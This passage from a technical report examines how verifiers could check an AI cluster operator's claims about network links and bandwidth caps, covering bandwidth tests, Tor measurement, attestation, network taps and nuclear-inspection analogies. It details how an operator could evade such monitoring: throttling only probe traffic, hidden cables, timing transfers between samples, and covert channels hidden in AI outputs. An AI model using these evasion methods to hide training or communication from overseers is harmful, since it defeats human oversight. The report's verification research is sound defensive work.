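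Even with an honest operator, neither method can measure a fast link behind a slow one. If the probes enter the cluster through a 1 Gb/s uplink, a 100 Gb/s link further in will appear to run at 1 Gb/s at most. The verifier needs a vantage point next to the link it wants to test.

### Proof of Backhaul

Some wireless networks pay individuals to host hotspots, and a host may be tempted to exaggerate the speed of its internet connection (the backhaul). *Proof of Backhaul* (Sheng, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) presents a flooding test that works even if the host, who corresponds to the operator in this report, has bribed some of the testers. The paper calls the testers challengers, and its main example has ten, of whom up to two may be corrupt.

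1. The verifier picks the challengers at random from a larger pool and sends them a start time, a new random message and a sending rate.
2. Each challenger signs the message together with a series of packet numbers and sends the signatures as its packets. Nobody without the challenger's secret key can produce them, so the operator can't claim packets that it hasn't received. The challengers time their packets to reach the operator's link together, and between them they send enough to fill it.
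3. The operator waits until it has as many packets as eight challengers would send. It then replies to every challenger with a hash, a short digest that it can calculate only from the packets themselves. The reply carries just 64 bytes of data.
4. Each challenger records how long the reply took and subtracts the normal network delay.
5. The operator states which packets it received. The challengers check this against the hash and report their times and packet counts to the verifier.
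6. The verifier divides the total amount of data by the median time, so that a few false reports can't distort the result much.

Corrupt challengers can still help the operator by sending their packets early over another link, or by handing over their secret keys. The verifier therefore multiplies the result by a correction factor:

(1 − 2β) / (1 − β)

β is the fraction of challengers that may be corrupt. With two out of ten, β is 0.2 and the factor is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The operator needed eight challengers' worth of packets to reply, but two of those could have avoided the link, so perhaps only six crossed it, and 6/8 is 0.75. A measured speed of 246 Mb/s becomes a guaranteed speed of about 184 Mb/s.

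Sheng and colleagues prove two guarantees for an idealised network in which fewer than a third of the challengers are corrupt:

- Soundness: the guaranteed speed never exceeds the link's true capacity, even if the operator is dishonest.
- Approximate completeness: an honest operator is credited with at least (1 − 2β)/(1 − β) of its true capacity, or 75% in the example, even if the corrupt challengers send nothing.

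In a simulated attack, two corrupt challengers rushed their packets to the operator of a 250 Mb/s link, which raised the measured speed to 331.5 Mb/s. The correction factor brought it back down to 249 Mb/s.

With ten honest challengers and tests of 100 ms, the results were:

| True speed (Mb/s) | Measured (Mb/s) | Error | Guaranteed (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 246 | 1.6% | 184 |
| 500 | 475 | 5% | 356 |
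| 750 | 705 | 6% | 529 |
| 1,000 | 921 | 8% | 691 |

Sheng and colleagues tested links of up to 1,000 Mb/s, which is slow for a data centre. The servers in *InfiniBand vs Ethernet for Multi-Node LLM Fine-Tuning* each have eight GPUs and eight 400 Gb/s network ports, so a single port is 400 times faster. A 100 ms test of one port would require about 5.5 GB of data, and ten challengers would each have to send at 40 Gb/s or more. The operator would also need a much faster machine, because calculating the hashes took about a tenth of the test time at 1,000 Mb/s. None of this looks impossible for challengers inside the building, but nobody has shown that the test would stay accurate at this speed.

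### Secure speed tests in Tor

Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, has had the same problem for longer. It passes traffic through thousands of servers run by volunteers and sends more to the faster ones, so a spy can observe more traffic by exaggerating a server's speed. Tor's original measuring system relied partly on the speeds that servers reported, and researchers showed that an attacker could inflate a server's share of the traffic by a factor of up to 177.

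In *FlashFlow*, Traudt, Jansen and Johnson (2020) proposed a replacement in which a team of measuring machines floods each server with blocks of random data for 30 seconds. The server has to decrypt and return the blocks, and the machines check about one in 100,000. That is enough because a 250 Mb/s server handles about 1.8 million blocks in that time, and one that forged them all would have roughly a one in 80 million chance of escaping detection.

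The server keeps serving ordinary users during the test and reports how much of their traffic it carried. It could overstate this amount, so FlashFlow counts such traffic only up to a quarter of the total. A server that carries no user traffic but reports the full quarter inflates its result by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33. In tests between 10 Mb/s and 1 Gb/s, FlashFlow came within 11% of the true speed 95% of the time.

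That limit of 1.33 assumes that each server has a fixed capacity of its own. One way around it is to obtain a high peak speed, which *DiProber* (2022) points out is often cheaper than the same speed all day. Another is to share capacity between servers. In *TorMult*, Sendner, Stang and colleagues (2023) put many Tor servers on one machine and gave the machine's whole capacity to whichever server Tor was measuring. They calculate that ten servers would together appear to have 9.9 times the machine's real capacity, and 120 servers about 92.5 times.

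An operator could use the same trick to pass off one cable as several declared links. But all these attacks make a network look faster than it is. Traudt and colleagues compare four systems by how much a dishonest server could overstate its bandwidth. They give no figure for understating it, presumably because a Tor server would gain nothing by doing so.

*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a newer scheme for checking machines that offer computing power to a shared network. It also sets only a minimum, passing a machine if its measured bandwidth is at least 90% of the declared figure. A 100 Gb/s link declared as 1 Gb/s would therefore pass.

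### A 1 MB/s cap on a 100 Gb/s cable

Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected the two servers in their prototype with a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link and concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop the training runs they tested from finishing in a reasonable time. The cable can carry 12.5 GB/s, 12,500 times the cap. A declared cap of this kind is only a setting on a switch or server, which the operator can change at any time.

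Suppose the verifier tests the cap by sending 10 MB/s for a minute:

| What the operator has done | Speed the verifier measures | Speed available to hidden training |
|---|---|---|
| Limited all traffic, as declared | 1 MB/s | 1 MB/s |
| Limited only the verifier's traffic | 1 MB/s | Up to 12,500 MB/s |
| Limited all traffic, but only during the test | 1 MB/s | Up to 12,500 MB/s afterwards |
| Forgotten to set the limit | 10 MB/s | Up to 12,500 MB/s |

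The test exposes the forgotten limit, and it would also expose one set in the wrong units. Scher and Thiergart's suggested cap is 1 Mb/s and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's is 1 MB/s, so a link set in megabytes instead of megabits would be eight times too fast. The test can't distinguish the first three rows.

Proof of Backhaul doesn't help here. With ten challengers and the usual allowance for two corrupt ones, it would certify a speed of at least 0.75 MB/s, which is true in all four cases. Its signatures stop the operator from answering too early, but the operator can still answer late. Location checks have the same weakness.

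Traudt and colleagues tested FlashFlow against a machine that could forward 890 Mb/s of Tor traffic, which they limited in software to speeds as low as 10 Mb/s. FlashFlow accurately measured the limit they had set. Sheng and colleagues likewise used a standard Linux tool to create their 250 Mb/s link. Limiting speed in software is a sensible way to test accuracy, but these tests also show that both systems report whatever limit the operator has chosen.

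A hidden training run wouldn't need the full speed for long. In one of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiments, a low-communication training run moved about 100 GB between the two servers. Transferring that much data would take 28 hours at the cap and eight seconds at the cable's full speed.

The verifier could also accuse an honest operator by mistake. In one FlashFlow test, a server with a software limit of 250 Mb/s let through a one-second burst before the limit took effect. A 100 ms test could fall entirely within such a burst and make a properly capped link look too fast. The operator should therefore declare how large a burst the limit allows, and the verifier should test for much longer than such a burst would last.

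### Can the verifier detect that the operator is slowing the test?

Traffic shapers sometimes leave traces. Karame and colleagues found that many could release packets only when the computer's system timer ticked, which restricts the speeds they can imitate:

possible speed = S × F / i, where i = 1, 2, 3, …

If a shaper releases packets only when its timer ticks, 250 times per second, a pair of 1,500-byte packets can appear to have crossed a link of 3 Mb/s, 1.5 Mb/s, 1 Mb/s and so on, but nothing in between. In a trial on 200 research machines, this pattern identified 76% of those using shapers. But by 2009 some Linux shapers no longer relied on the timer. When Karame and colleagues combined the test with a search for unusual changes over time, they caught about 75% of false claims but wrongly flagged 18.6% of machines whose claims were true.

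Detecting a shaper is also less useful for checking an interconnect limit than for checking an ordinary connection. An honest operator may well use a shaper to enforce the declared cap, so its presence isn't evidence of cheating. The verifier needs to know whether the shaper applies to everyone's traffic.

The verifier could try to make its test look like ordinary traffic, so that the operator doesn't know which traffic to slow. Sendner and colleagues' results suggest that this is difficult. They trained a classifier to distinguish Tor's speed tests from users' traffic without using addresses or encrypted contents. It scored above 99% on a standard accuracy measure and needed only the first five packets. *DiProber* calls stealthier bandwidth probing an open research question.

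Disguising the test should be even harder on a capped link. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, serving text took about 10 KB/s between servers, so testing whether the link can exceed 1 MB/s would take at least a hundred times the normal traffic. The operator can also hold the test to 1 MB/s without recognising it, by limiting all traffic except packets between the machines doing the hidden training.

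Random timing helps a little more. FlashFlow keeps its schedule secret, so a server can't prepare for a test. This would make it risky for an operator to switch the cap on by hand before each test, but it wouldn't deter the operator from permanently exempting its own traffic from the cap.

### Loading one link and watching another

The verifier can also test two links at once to see whether they share capacity. Suppose the operator declares links A and B as separate 1 Gb/s connections. The verifier sends as much as it can over B and gets 1 Gb/s. It then floods A as well, and B drops to 500 Mb/s. When the flood on A stops, B returns to 1 Gb/s. If this happens every time, the two links almost certainly depend on the same piece of equipment.

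Traudt and colleagues suggest this method for catching Tor servers that share a machine. Tor's normal tests seldom catch them because Tor usually measures the servers at different times.

Other methods don't need such an obvious drop in speed. *Shared Bottleneck Detecction Based on Trend Line Regression for Multipath Transmission* (2018) describes an early one by Rubenstein and colleagues. Packets that pass through the same congested link tend to be delayed or lost at the same moments. If delays on A match those on B more closely than delays within a single stream match each other, the two streams probably share a point of congestion.

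If A belongs to one cluster and B to another, and the operator says that they have no equipment in common, a test that finds shared equipment can contradict that declaration. But the shared equipment may be a router at the internet provider, so the verifier has to measure from close to both links. Even a shared switch does not prove that data can pass between the clusters, because a switch can keep two networks apart.

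A negative result is weak evidence, because these tests detect congestion and the operator can avoid it. If links A and B run over one 100 Gb/s cable and the operator limits each to 1 Gb/s, the verifier's traffic fills only 2% of the cable. Neither link slows the other, so they appear separate. The test is less likely to detect hidden capacity the more of it there is.

Some network equipment hides sharing even when no one intends to deceive. Fair queuing gives each stream of traffic its own queue and an equal share of the link, so B doesn't slow down as long as it uses less than its share. *Detecting Fair Queuing for Better Congestion Control* (Bachl, Fabini and Zseby, 2020) describes a way to detect it. A sender starts two streams over the same path, one twice as fast as the other, and keeps doubling both rates until both streams lose packets. On a 30 Mb/s link, streams of 20 and 40 Mb/s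 would normally get 10 and 20 Mb/s through, the same fraction of each. With fair queuing, both get 15 Mb/s. The method was right 98% of the time on simulated links of 5 to 50 Mb/s. A verifier could use it to check whether fair queuing might explain a negative result on such a link, though it wouldn't reveal separate fixed limits on A and B.

Sinha, Papadopoulos and Heidemann compare the pattern of gaps between packet pairs on two paths, which can detect a shared busy link even if it isn't the slowest on either path. An operator could probably defeat this method by holding the packets briefly and sending them on at regular intervals, which would erase the pattern.

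### What would give an upper bound?

As of December 2026, no published method appears to establish an upper bound on a link's capacity from probes alone if the operator is willing to slow the probes. The methods that come closest require something outside the operator's control on or near the link.

Karame and colleagues propose a trusted router at the far end of the operator's link. The operator sends it two large packets, and the router checks that the second starts arriving as soon as the first finishes. If so, the operator can't have delayed the second packet, and the time each packet takes to arrive gives the link's real speed. On a 100 Gb/s cable, a 1,500-byte packet arrives in 0.12 microseconds, even if a software cap allows only one packet every 1.5 ms. The router could therefore expose a fast cable declared as a slow one. It couldn't show that a cap on a cable declared as fast will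 stay in place after the test. That would require a device that enforces the cap.

Scher and Thiergart don't rely on bandwidth tests for their interconnect limit. Besides inspectors and cameras, they call for monitoring the supply chain, so that nobody can tamper with an approved low-speed cable to make it faster.

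## Can any number of probes show that no other link exists?

No number of probes can show this if a dishonest operator controls both ends of a hidden link and keeps the verifier's traffic off it. Leak tests, delay maps and bandwidth tests all miss a private cable that their packets never cross, and so would a more sophisticated probe. This argument rests on premises that don't always hold, and probing becomes somewhat more useful when one of them fails.

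### Two worlds with the same record

In world 1, the cluster is connected exactly as declared. World 2 is identical except for a private cable from one of the cluster's servers to a machine in another building. The operator owns both ends and sends only its own training data over the cable.

The verifier has learned nothing before its first probe, so it sends the same one in both worlds. The probe doesn't cross the cable, and every machine replies as it would in world 1, so the reply is the same too. The verifier chooses its second probe based on that reply, so the second probe is also the same, and so on for a million probes. The same is true if an AI system chooses each probe. If the verifier chooses at random, or the network adds random delays, every possible record still has the same probability in both worlds.

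Any rule for interpreting the record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both:

P(alarm | hidden cable) = P(alarm | no hidden cable)

A rule that caught 80% of these cables would also accuse 80% of honest operators.

The argument has four premises:

1. The operator controls every machine that could reveal the link, and makes them all behave as if it didn't exist.
2. The link never carries or answers a packet from the verifier.
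3. Traffic on the link has no measurable effect on anything the verifier tests.
4. The verifier has no evidence except its own packets, the replies and their timing.

Computer scientists have proved similar results about "Byzantine" machines, which may behave in any way, including lying in concert. Nesterenko and Tixeuil, in *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, ask whether honest machines can map a network by exchanging lists of their neighbours. Suppose that in a network of honest machines, p correctly concludes that two others, q and r, have no link between them. If q and r were instead linked and dishonest, they could send exactly the same messages as before, and p would receive the same messages and wrongly reach the same conclusion. The proof works even if all the machines run in lock-step, which normally exposes a machine that fails to send a message.

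Nesterenko and Tixeuil don't use cryptography, but signatures wouldn't help, because q and r can sign their false lists. In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov assume authenticated messages and still find a class of faults that nobody can detect. They call a fault non-observable if everything the honest machines know is consistent with a network where all machines are honest. A detector would have to accuse a machine in the faulty network and none in the honest one, based on the same information. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* gives the example of a storage server that falsely reports a full disk. Other machines can't check the claim without knowing what is on the disk.

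None of these papers discusses AI clusters, so it is an inference that their proofs apply to a connectivity declaration, with the verifier taking the place of the honest machines.

A hidden link can do harm without being detected, because the harm comes from the training run, which the verifier can't observe. The operator can therefore hide the link perfectly and still use it at full speed. In other systems, engineers can often ignore undetectable faults because hiding a fault limits the harm it does. *GeoShield* (2025), a design for control systems that span several regions, accepts that a compromised machine can appear correct unless somebody has a trusted way to inspect its internal state. It ignores such machines because a machine that does what a correct one would do causes no harm. Avramopoulos and Rexford similarly argue that an attacker who drops fewer packets to avoid detection also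 does less damage.

Stealth probing, which disguises a verifier's packets as customers' packets, doesn't help find hidden links either. It stops an operator from treating the two differently, which matters on a link that is supposed to carry customers' packets. On a hidden link, the operator can drop everything except its own traffic. Both ends could ignore any packet that lacks a valid signature, which the verifier can't produce without the operator's key.

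### When a premise fails

The applications to clusters below are also inferences, except where a source is named.

Probing regains most of its power if the operator is mistaken rather than dishonest. Nobody has blocked the probes or prepared the replies, so a forgotten modem may well answer a leak test. Some forgotten links will still not respond, such as a private line that has routes only for the far site's addresses.

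Running software on a machine inside the cluster helps the verifier only if that machine is at one end of the hidden link. Even then, a rented job may miss the link, because the operator can hide a network card from its customers, so the verifier needs control of the whole machine. If it controls 100 servers chosen at random from 10,000, and the hidden cable runs from just one server, the chance that it controls the right one is 1%.

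The hidden link may also share equipment that the verifier can send traffic through. If hidden traffic and the verifier's traffic pass through the same port, each can slow the other. This is easier to detect on a slower port. A hidden transfer of 1 Gb/s would fill a 1 Gb/s management port, and the verifier would almost certainly notice. On a 400 Gb/s port, the same transfer would use 0.25% of the capacity, well below the errors in Proof of Backhaul's speed tests. The operator could also pause the hidden transfer during a test. Even a clear slowdown shows only that other traffic is using the port, and that traffic could be another customer's.

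An honest third party at the far end, such as the telecommunications carrier that leases out the cable, changes the result much more. Nesterenko and Tixeuil describe a procedure called Detector. If a link has at least one honest end, Detector guarantees that either every honest machine learns of the link or one of them detects that somebody is lying. The guarantee requires more separate routes through the network than there are dishonest machines, so that the liars can't block or alter every copy of a report. The verifier should therefore contact the carrier directly, not through the operator.

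If a carrier says there is a cable and the operator denies it, messages alone can't always establish who is right, as Nesterenko and Tixeuil prove. Somebody would then have to go and look. The verifier also has to know which carrier to ask, and an operator can avoid being reported by laying its own cable or using a friendly carrier.

Finally, the verifier may have evidence other than packets. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov warn that their results may not apply where other kinds of evidence are available. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as possible sources. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and a single hidden cable may need very few accomplices.

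### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clusters have an undeclared link, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If it catches 80 of the 100, then 20 clusters with a link pass along with the 900 that have none. The chance that a cluster with a clean result has an undeclared link is 20/920, or about 2%. In general:

P(link | clean result) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

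Here p is the chance of a link before the test, and c is the share of links that the test catches.

| Share of links caught | Chance of a link after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The hard part is knowing which row applies, because the published accounts of leak tests don't give c. A verifier would have to guess c or plant its own links to measure it.

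A single value of c also hides an important difference. Suppose operators forgot 80 of the 100 links and deliberately hid the other 20, and the test catches 90% of the forgotten links and none of the hidden ones. It finds 72 links, and 928 clusters pass:

| Type of link | Chance before the test | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 8.0% | 0.9% |
| Deliberately hidden | 2.0% | 2.2% |
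| Either | 10.0% | 3.0% |

The overall risk falls by more than two thirds, but the risk of a deliberately hidden link rises slightly. This is because the test has removed 72 clusters with forgotten links from the group and none with hidden links. The result should reassure only a verifier who worries more about honest mistakes than about deception.

Repeating the test helps only if the link sometimes answers. The chance of missing it every time is:

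P(miss) = (1 − a × r)ⁿ

- a is the fraction of the time that the link is up.
- r is the chance that a probe gets an answer while the link is up.
- n is the number of independent probes.

If a link is up 5% of the time and always answers when it is up, sixty probes miss it with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If it answers only one probe in ten while it is up, sixty probes miss it 74% of the time, and the verifier needs about 600 to reduce that to 5%. If it never answers, r is zero and no number of probes will find it. In the mixed example above, endless probing could at best find all 80 forgotten links. The 20 hidden ones would remain among 920 clusters, so the overall risk would never fall below 2.2%.

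The probes also have to be independent. An operator who uses the link five percent of the time might use it for 72 minutes every night, from 3:00 to 4:12. Sixty probes on one afternoon would all miss it. The verifier should spread the probes over random times of day and keep the schedule secret.

Auditors get much better results from a similar formula when they can sample from a complete set of records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affects 0.1% of records, however much traffic there is. This works because every record could be selected, but traffic on a hidden cable leaves no record to sample. The design assumes that physical monitoring forces all traffic past the recording equipment, and the paper leaves the search for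 secret communication devices out of scope.

### How nuclear inspectors report finding nothing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, has long had to decide what it can conclude from finding nothing. IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* distinguishes two main findings: a narrower one that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and a broader one that *all* nuclear material did. For the broader finding, the agency must also have finished looking for undeclared material and activities and found no indication of any. It can reach this finding only for a country that has accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

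Even then, the IAEA doesn't draw the broader conclusion automatically. According to a statement by the EU (2026) on the agency's report for 2025, 75 countries had the broader conclusion. Another 63 had the necessary agreements, but the agency was still evaluating them. It drew no conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities because it couldn't verify what Iran had previously declared. A verifier who can only send probes has less evidence than the IAEA has in a country without an Additional Protocol, where inspectors can at least enter declared sites.

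In 1991, the IAEA's members asked it to verify that South Africa had declared all its nuclear installations and material. Inspectors audited records going back to the 1970s, took samples and visited every location they asked to see, including a military target range in the Kalahari Desert. The agency's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the team "found no evidence" that the list of facilities was incomplete.

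The next year, President F. W. de Klerk invited the agency to examine the remnants of a nuclear weapons programme. *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*, a document from the time, puts the likely number of devices at six. South Africa had dismantled them before it put its material under inspection. The 1992 finding about material held up. According to ISIS's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015), the IAEA concluded in September 1993 that the country had satisfactorily declared its highly enriched uranium. But finding "no evidence" of missing facilities did not mean that South Africa had never built a bomb.

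Uranium inspectors can also compare what went into a plant with what came out, because the plant can't send uranium elsewhere and still have it. A verifier of network links can't make this comparison, because an operator can copy data over a hidden cable and keep the original.

### Why an alarm may be false

At both South African enrichment plants, the team calculated an apparent discrepancy in the amount of uranium-235. At the older plant, it found that other records, including electricity consumption and equipment running hours, were consistent with the declared production. It judged that poor accounting might explain the gap. Managers had put a low value on depleted uranium, and the plant had no formal programme for measuring it.

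A verifier of AI clusters should expect similar puzzles. When a main uplink fails, traffic may switch to a backup line through another provider and seem to arrive over an undeclared link. This is a false alarm if the operator declared the backup, but if the operator forgot to, the verifier has found a real undeclared link, though not a deception. Nearly every server is also on a management network as well as the compute fabric, so a test for machines on two networks would flag almost the entire cluster unless the declaration lists both.

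Mistakes in a landmark's recorded position can look like hidden shortcuts. Suppose the record puts a landmark 900 km from the cluster, so a reply over fibre should take at least 9 ms, and an authenticated reply arrives in 4 ms. No hidden link can explain this, since light would need 6 ms for the round trip even through air. The position or the timing must be wrong. A reply in 7 ms could mean that the operator has a radio link or that the landmark is closer than recorded. The verifier can check the landmark's position by timing its replies to other landmarks whose positions are known. It should do this before the test, because discarding anomalous measurements afterwards could also discard the one that exposed a real link.

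Missing replies can mislead too. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov point out that unless message delays have a known limit, a missing message can always arrive later and show that a suspicion based on its absence was wrong. Avramopoulos and Rexford note that in a test between two end machines, a failure of one of those machines can look like a network fault.

Even a definite contradiction may not identify what is wrong. In an example from Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, two machines each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and reports 23. At least one of the three must be faulty, but we can't tell which from the total alone. Similarly, when a trace contradicts a declaration, the cause could be the operator's equipment, the internet provider's or the verifier's own.

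Suppose the test also raises a false alarm for 5% of the 900 clusters that have no undeclared link, which is 45 clusters:

| Share of links caught | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 5% | 5 | 45 | 10% |

In the second row, an alarm tells the verifier nothing, because 10% was the chance of a link before the test.

Repeating probes makes a false alarm more likely. If each probe has an independent 0.1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5.8% after 60 probes and 63% after 1,000. If a link never responds to probes, sending more of them won't detect it and will only make a false alarm more likely.

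An alarm should therefore lead to a second test by a different method and a request for an explanation before anyone accuses the operator. The operator might show the contract for a backup line or let an inspector trace the cable. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would stop an operator from dismissing every alarm as a fault in the test.

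## What does equipment on the wire or inside the building add?

Equipment at the cluster can measure the operator's own traffic, which probes can't do. A counter or tap on a cable records hidden training data as well as the verifier's packets, so it can support the speed claim in a way that no bandwidth test can. But each device covers only its own cable, so to support the completeness claim, someone also has to inspect the building and check that every cable leaving it passes through a tap.

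### Monitors that the operator runs

The least intrusive option is software that the operator installs on its own servers to report how much data they exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test of such a monitor in July 2026, using two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each server had two A100 chips, and a 100 Gb/s link connected the two servers. A small program on each server read the traffic counters and sent the readings to a database every 15 seconds.

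| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Almost nothing, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Bursts of about 700 KB/s |
| Serving text | About 10 KB/s |

The ordinary training runs used two quite different models, and both runs produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as serving text. In the low-communication run, the servers trained separately for 500 steps between synchronizations. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected the run because each burst of traffic was at least 150 times the alarm threshold of 1 MB/s.

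Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that, with sampling every 15 seconds, an operator could time its transfers to fall between samples. A second alarm limits this by going off when the total exceeds 2 GB in an hour. To avoid setting it off, the low-communication run would have had to spread its 100 GB over at least 50 hours.

Legitimate traffic could also set off the second alarm. Image generation at a steady 700 KB/s would total 2.5 GB in an hour. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limits too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or loading models through a server that the verifier trusts.

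A production cluster may be harder to monitor. The models in the test fitted on one or two chips, while commercial services often spread a model over many servers, which then have to exchange more data.

The monitor takes roughly two weeks' work for one engineer. Some AI companies already limit outgoing bandwidth to make their models harder to steal, so they may have similar tools. But the operator can easily fake the monitor's reports, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. The monitor also covered only the main network card and the connections inside each server, so a second network card or a management port could have carried any amount of data without raising an alarm. An operator-run monitor therefore supports the speed claim only for the links it covers, and only if the operator is honest.

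Moving the bandwidth limit into separate hardware would make it harder to fake. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors, to limit the bandwidth of each tray of chips. A verifier would still need to control the DPUs' software and prevent the operator from connecting a cable that bypasses the DPUs.

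### Does attestation cover the cables?

With attestation, a signed statement from the device replaces the operator's word. NVIDIA's switches and chips can produce one in three steps:

1. The verifier sends the device a new random number.
2. A security component in the device signs the random number together with hashes of the device's firmware, using a private key.
3. The verifier checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

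The verifier should always supply the random number. If nobody does, the management controller in NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray can generate one, and the verifier then can't be sure the answer is new.

A device's attestation statement covers very little about cabling. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* defines attestation as a check on the authenticity and integrity of a device's hardware and software. For the GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA lists what is attested: firmware, the configuration of a programmable chip, the programs that start the operating system, and some startup settings. The list doesn't include cables or routing tables.

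Connections inside the server are a small exception. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* includes an optional list of identifiers for the connections between an NVLink switch and its GPUs. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a tool that attests each device and then checks that the devices are connected in the expected configuration. In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, this check covers eight GPUs and four switches in a single system. It could expose a wrong connection between them, but it doesn't cover the network cables leaving the server.

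NVIDIA's recent network cards can attest too. A verifier could use this to confirm that a card is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not to learn where its cable goes. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covered attesting a whole rack as one system. That might extend the wiring check to a rack, but a verifier would still need other evidence about cables that run between racks or out of the building.

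NVIDIA also asks cloud companies to provide a map of the switches above each server. According to NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility*, the map helps customers place their jobs efficiently. The operator produces this map, and it leaves out the management network, so it is closer to a declaration of connectivity than to evidence for one.

Attestation mainly supports the endpoint claim, by showing that a genuine device with known firmware answered. It could support the speed claim if the approved firmware enforced a cap that the operator couldn't change. Rival governments might not accept this evidence, because they would have to trust NVIDIA's keys and chips.

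### Network taps

A tap records what crosses a cable without relying on the operator's servers. On optical fibre, a passive tap can be a splitter that diverts 5% or 10% of the light to a detector. An active tap receives each packet and sends it on, which adds delay but allows the device to hold or alter traffic. Copper cables need active electronics, which Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects will take at least a year to bring to production.

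#### The gateway device

Cankaya and colleagues propose an active tap for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It works as follows for outgoing data:

1. The device overwrites parts of each packet's header that the operator could otherwise use to hide messages. It fills them with random numbers to which both sides contribute, so neither side can choose the result.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
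3. It calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives.
5. The operator stores the original data, and the verifier stores the hashes with the times.
6. Later, the verifier picks a hash. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the AI computation and checks that the output produces the same hash. The verifier learns the outcome without reading the data.

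Hashing packets in larger groups means fewer hashes to store but more work for each check. Checking a single hash for a whole month would require repeating a month of computation. A group can also end partway through an answer, and the operator has to keep track of such splits. For example, if a hash covers 150 packets, and two answers take 120 and 70 packets, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second.

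The operator would have to store a great deal. For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, at 200 bytes per token:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB/s, or about 1.26 million terabytes per year

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that enough hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. They consider this an upper limit because most of the bytes to be stored are repetitive formatting around each token.

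#### Can the hashing keep up?

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests at 400 Gb/s, a common speed inside AI data centres. A server with 32 processor cores kept up using either of two fast hash functions when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer. None of the functions tested kept up with 64-byte packets, which can arrive at 595 million per second on a full link. A DPU's hashing hardware reached only about 162 Gb/s.

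A dishonest operator might flood the tap with tiny packets so that it misses others. The verifier could have the tap count the packets it fails to hash and treat missed packets as a reason to investigate.

The two fast functions are also hard to combine with the gateway design because they use a secret key. The operator needs that key to check the verifier's hashes, but might be able to use it to construct false data that produces the right hash. BLAKE3, which doesn't need a key, kept up only when the packets were 9,000 bytes. Cankaya and colleagues suggest running SHA-3, which also doesn't need a key, on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. Amodo Design has not yet tested FPGAs.

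#### What taps would cost

Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs serving a language model sends out about 0.77 Gb/s. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gb/s. Even if the real traffic were a hundred times higher, the taps would need only about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of that size, cost about $9.3 billion, so taps on its uplinks would add just under 0.01%.

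Taps inside the data centre would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, depending on where the verifier puts them. A group of 256 GPUs can exchange more than 200 terabits per second with other groups, far too much to record. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre and connecting one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to the recording equipment. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would probably be enough to catch a training run that lasts for weeks, but could easily miss a single short transfer.

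#### Which claims a tap supports

A tap supports the link claim by showing that traffic crosses a declared cable. It is even more useful for the speed claim because it records the operator's own transfers as well as the verifier's. It can therefore distinguish an operator who caps all traffic from one who caps only the verifier's, which a bandwidth test can't do. If a full record shows that a cable never carried more than 1 MB/s in a month, the operator complied with the cap that month, even if the cable could carry 12,500 times as much. An active tap could also enforce the cap.

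A tap provides evidence only about traffic on the cable it monitors. Cankaya's first requirement is that no traffic can bypass the taps, and placing several along a path can help detect unexpected routes. Taps between pods also miss traffic within a pod. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, so an entire training run could take place inside one without crossing a tap.

A tapped cable can also carry hidden messages. AI outputs can vary slightly when a computer repeats the same calculation, and an operator could use that variation to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send out about 40 Mb/s (5 MB/s) this way. That is more than a third of what one pod needs for the low-communication training described earlier. They think making AI calculations exactly repeatable could largely close this channel.

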